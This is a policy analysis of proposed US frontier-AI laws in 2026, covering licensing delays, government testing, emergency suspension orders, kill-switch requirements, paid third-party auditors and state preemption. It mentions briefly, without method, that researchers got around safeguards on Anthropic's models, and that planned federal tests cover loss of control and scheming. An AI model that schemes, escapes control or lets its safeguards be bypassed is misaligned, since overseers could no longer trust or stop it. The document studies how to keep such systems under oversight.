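Licensing can delay a safe model considerably, and the wait for a review may be longer than the review itself. For example, an office might have one team that needs 30 days to review a model, while five laboratories each submit two models a year at random times. The team would be busy for 300 days a year, and the standard formula for such queues gives an average wait of 69 days before a review starts. If a newcomer submits one more model a year, the average wait rises to 141 days. A second team would cut that to about four days.

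Congress could remove most of the delay in reviews by funding enough reviewers that some are sometimes idle. Extra staff would not remove the advantage of familiarity between regulators and established companies, which helped large drug companies get faster approvals from the FDA. A new laboratory would also have to trust officials who could refuse to approve its only product.

### Testing by the government

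A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would give the Department of Energy 90 days to start standardised evaluations, some of them classified, of the most powerful AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The tests would cover loss of control, scheming, use by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to civil liberties and competition.

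In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A practical advantage of choosing the Energy Department is that it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so its staff can check whether a model reveals classified weapons knowledge that most private assessors are not allowed to see.

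Testing can reveal a danger, but someone must have the power to act on the result. Under OpenAI's 2026 proposal, CAISI would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) concluded that the strength of this check would depend on CAISI's capacity. In the one-team example, a model would spend an average of 99 days waiting and under review, so with a 60-day deadline, many models would be released before the team finished reviewing them. A deadline protects new developers from indefinite delays, but if the agency is short of staff, the public bears the risk of unfinished reviews.

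### The Senate's duty of care

The Senate's main negotiators considered a different approach in September. John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

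A duty of care by itself does not make companies wait. It deters them mainly through the threat of court action after something goes wrong, and that threat is weak if the damage is larger than the company's assets. The power to block would partly offset this weakness.

The main burden a duty of care places on a newcomer is uncertainty about which precautions are enough. Courts often judge whether a precaution was reasonable partly by what others in the industry do. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had 200 people working on safety, a lab with 50 employees might fear that a court would hold it to their standard. Congress could reduce this problem by having a regulator publish precautions that count as sufficient, as the EU has done with its code of practice.

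### Voluntary review backed by export controls

The Trump administration has chosen voluntary cooperation, at least officially. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for frontier developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release. A voluntary review takes only as much time as the company agrees to, but it can't prevent a release if the company refuses to take part.

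Yet the government used compulsion in the same month. After researchers found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models. Mills says this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights. Mowshowitz says the treatment of Fable 5 proves that officials can already take a model down first and argue later. He thinks they did it in a "terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies and made American technology look unreliable.

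This episode changes what new laws should be compared with. Without a statute, officials can still use their discretion to regulate developers through letters to individual companies. A small laboratory can't easily predict what will trigger such a letter, and any company out of favour with the administration has reason to fear one. Export controls also suit the danger poorly, since they restrict foreign access to a model that could do just as much harm at home.

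### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let developers release models without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could stop a model's development, internal use or release in an emergency. Under the July text, an order would require an imminent catastrophic risk and have to follow set steps, according to the summary from Lori Trahan's office.

1. The secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which expires after 45 days. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
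2. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.
3. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. It can then go to the federal district court in Washington and appeal from there.

An order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, so the company argues its case while the model is suspended. Under the bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary could also issue narrow orders that forbid a single use, cut off one group of customers, or allow the model only with a particular safeguard. An order would normally cover modified versions too, so a developer could not avoid it by fine-tuning the model. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day.

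This design causes no delay unless officials suspect a model. But a provisional order followed by a final one could last 135 days, or about four and a half months. That is longer than the best closed models have recently stayed ahead of open-weight ones, so a newcomer with one closed model could lose its entire lead. It might go out of business even if it won its hearing. Compensating developers for mistaken orders would reduce that risk.

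Emergency orders are also a limited safeguard. The secretary can order a developer not to publish a model's weights but can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. An early warning such as the Hugging Face break-in, which caused little economic loss, might not meet the standard of imminent catastrophe.

Favouritism is a real risk because the secretary is a political appointee and would have to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. The hearing, the court review and compulsory reports to Congress would make abuse harder. The bill would also make these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would replace some of the present discretion with a known procedure, though officials might still find other legal grounds.

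The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. It would also require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). An emergency order is useless without that ability, and it also depends on someone noticing the problem in time, which OpenAI failed to do in July. Lawmakers would also need to specify how this requirement applies to open-weight models.

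### Anthropic's draft bill

In June, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block or reverse dangerous releases. The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would make that power much harder to use. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

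The draft would require developers to use outside evaluators, but those evaluators could certify themselves as qualified and would not need a government licence. The Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what makes a model safe enough. The draft would also override the main state laws on frontier safety, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Hashim did find that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including good provisions on company security and ways to deal with containment failures and automated AI research.

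Anthropic's Anthony Cimino defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because the company was still working out how to turn Amodei's ideas on pacing into law. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He wanted courts to act quickly, as they can when a workplace or a chemical is dangerous. He added that the draft's risk threshold came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider that threshold.

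Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent, unlike ordinary dangers such as workplace accidents and chemical leaks. He added that an evaluator chosen by the laboratory might be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory.

A calculation supports suspending the model before the court rules. Suppose the case takes 30 days. If the officials are right, leaving the model available during that time carries a 1 percent chance of $500 billion in damage, an expected loss of $5 billion. If they are wrong, a 30-day suspension costs the developer and its customers $1 billion. On these assumptions, suspension is the better choice whenever the officials have more than a one-in-six chance of being right.

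The calculation assumes that officials are honest, which Anthropic has reason to doubt after the export letter. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company "targeted by a capricious executive branch". The FRONTIER Act addresses most of this worry by putting the burden of proof on the government soon after the suspension begins. A newcomer would probably fare better under that system than in a full court case, which a company with a large legal department can more easily afford.

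| Proposal | Who decides | What happens to the model in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | An official | Stays off the market until approval |
| OpenAI's proposal | The developer, after advice from CAISI | Waits until the evaluation or the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Secretary of Commerce | Stops as soon as the developer receives an order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Stays available until the judge rules |

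### An assessor the developer chooses and pays

Officials who rely on private assessors face an old problem in auditing. The company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that finds too many faults may lose the client.

Under the July text, each very large developer would hire an IVO of its choice. King considers competition between IVOs a strength because developers would avoid any that were slow, incompetent or expensive. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which governments would set goals and license private regulators, which would compete over how to achieve them. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, also welcomed the prospect of a competitive market. But developers might also avoid an IVO for being strict. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI warned that auditors under Anthropic's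 draft would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking an audit of an AI developer's safety practices may be harder than measuring a factory's smoke again, because honest experts may disagree about those practices. The experiment is still strong evidence that how auditors are hired and paid affects what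 they report.

The July text has some of these protections. An IVO would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, disclose its funding and publish a redacted version of each report through the developer. The Under Secretary could order a fresh assessment to check an earlier one, as with the rechecked readings in Gujarat. An IVO would also have a reason to put problems in writing. It would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had ignored its advice.

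An IVO would still depend heavily on its clients. If three IVOs shared five large laboratories, at least one IVO would have no more than one as a client, and losing that client would end all its income from this work. The July text would also protect IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This would make it easier to start an IVO without expensive insurance, but it would also remove one reason for IVOs to be careful.

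An IVO would have no power to stop a model. It would send its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that response was enough. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. The bill lists fines for refusing access or failing to respond, but none for responding on time and rejecting the recommendations. Regulators might be able to close that gap with detailed rules.

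The standard is also loose. A developer's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits could pass even if it had a 1 percent chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $50 billion.

Congress could copy the Gujarat experiment by having the Under Secretary assign IVOs and pay them from fees on developers. It could instead start with government assessors, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* recommends because a private market does not yet exist. Officials could then gradually hand the work to approved private assessors while keeping their own authority to act. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise suggests that for roughly five frontier laboratories, government assessors could be faster and more independent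 than a new private industry.

Employees can also provide information that developers have not selected. The July text would let any member of the public, including an employee, confidentially report a critical safety incident such as the theft of a model. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation of the regime itself, such as a company misleading its IVO.

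Two proposals from 19 November are still open to changes like these. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act and asked for comments, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Their plan combines safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties with an emergency power against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work.

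### Whether a shortage of auditors would delay newcomers

Qualified auditors will probably be scarce at first. King expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes to set up IVOs. Some of those engineers will own shares in their former employers, which could conflict with the independence rules. The White House is already raising demand by telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every four months would add 15 evaluations a year for five laboratories.

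Under the July text, only very large developers would need an IVO, so a shortage of IVOs would not affect most newcomers. Middle-tier laboratories need a compliance auditor. The auditor does not need a licence, but it must have experience working with frontier safety specialists, so it would recruit from the same small group of people as IVOs.

Even if auditors were in short supply, a laboratory could release its model while it looked for one, because the bill does not require a finished audit before release. A large developer must file a registration statement before it may develop or sell a frontier model, but officials have no general power to reject a complete statement. A shortage would therefore expose a newcomer more to higher fees and possible fines for missing a deadline than to a delayed launch.

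That would change if Congress required a favourable audit before release. Established companies could sign long contracts with the best assessors, and a newcomer might wait months for someone to examine its only product. To prevent this, the government could assess any developer that could not find an auditor after looking for 60 days. The July text does at least require the Government Accountability Office to report annually on IVOs' capacity, independence and any barriers to setting one up, which would give Congress a warning.

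### How many state laws reach frontier developers

Companies that want a single national regulator argue that fifty sets of rules would hurt small firms most. Dean Ball makes the same argument in a draft federal statute, which says that a "proliferating patchwork" of state rules on how developers design, train and release models impedes competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities". The argument is sound because a small firm has to do as much work as a large one to read each law, even if the law turns out not to apply.

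However, few state laws target frontier developers. The American Enterprise Institute examines three, from California, New York and Illinois, which all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws overlap heavily, and most start-ups fall below the thresholds in California and New York. Where deadlines differ, a developer can meet the shorter one everywhere.

If the first law costs a developer $1 million a year and each similar law adds a tenth of that, three laws cost $1.2 million and fifty would cost $5.9 million. Even the higher figure is less than 2 percent of annual development spending for a company that has just entered the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Contradictory laws would do more harm. King warns that they could force a company to make separate products for different states or to leave some states. The three existing laws do not seem to have had that effect,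 but more states may pass laws, and Massachusetts is considering mandatory evaluations that none of the three requires.

Start-ups mostly complain about state rules on uses of AI, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place. Overriding state frontier laws would therefore help a few large developers but do little for the small companies that people most often cite to justify it.

### How far federal law would override the states

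Trump's December 2025 executive order could direct federal agencies to challenge state laws, but no executive order can repeal them. Under later proposals, Congress would preempt state laws to very different extents.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state frontier safety laws |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Agencies challenge state laws in the meantime; Congress should replace conflicting ones |
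| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Preempts state rules on model development for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bars new state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Overrides state laws, with the extent unsettled |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Similar to July, but also stops states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |
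| November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | Leave stronger state laws in force |

The three-year freeze that Roll Call reported in June drew immediate opposition. More than 200 state legislators from both parties and 42 states signed a letter against it, according to King. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Such a ceiling would stop states from demanding more than Congress does. Three years is also a long time in this field, where the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's incidents and the call for pacing all came within four months of the draft.

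Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft over seven weeks. They narrowed preemption from a broad freeze to three specific functions, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes. They also preserved generally applicable laws, protections for minors and state rules on how people use AI. The changes led Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, to endorse the July bill, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the remaining preemption.

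It was unclear whether the July bill would override existing state laws. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations", which might suggest that older ones would survive. But Trahan's office, in its summary, cited the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the kind the clause was aimed at, and Hashim concludes that the bill would override them. Developers might have needed a court ruling to learn which rules still applied, defeating the purpose of a single national standard.

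In September, at least 18 organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), urged the Senate to set a strong federal minimum and let states go further. They also asked that the government, not the companies, set binding standards. The November bills adopt a federal minimum. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants to leave room for Utah to write its own safeguards.

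Cimino has defended some preemption of state law, but only in exchange for a national policy generally stronger and broader than individual states could achieve. He said the preemption in Anthropic's proposal should be "scalpel-like" and the draft was not precise enough. The company promised to clarify that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

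State enforcement of a federal law is a compromise between letting states set stricter rules and barring them from doing so. Under the July text, state attorneys general could opt in to receive companies' incident reports and sue over violations. A developer would have one set of reporting rules, and states could act if federal officials were too close to the industry or did nothing. If the federal Attorney General brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would pause, so the company would not have to fight both at once.

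### What a new Congress can change

Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. Cruz, who cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess, will lose control of the Senate Commerce Committee's agenda. Johnson will no longer have the speaker's power to keep a bill off the House floor.

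The change makes broad preemption less likely, since many Democrats oppose it. But Democrats will still need Republican support to pass most bills, which require 60 votes in the Senate. Cimino noted that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that leaves states free to regulate. Trump, who called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

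If Congress does nothing, states can continue to pass their own laws. Developers that want a single national rule therefore have more reason than before to accept a demanding one, and supporters of strong safeguards have less reason to give up state laws for a weak national rule. New companies need clear exemptions and quick decisions more than uniform rules for large laboratories. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam have started a caucus to give small AI businesses more say in writing a federal framework.
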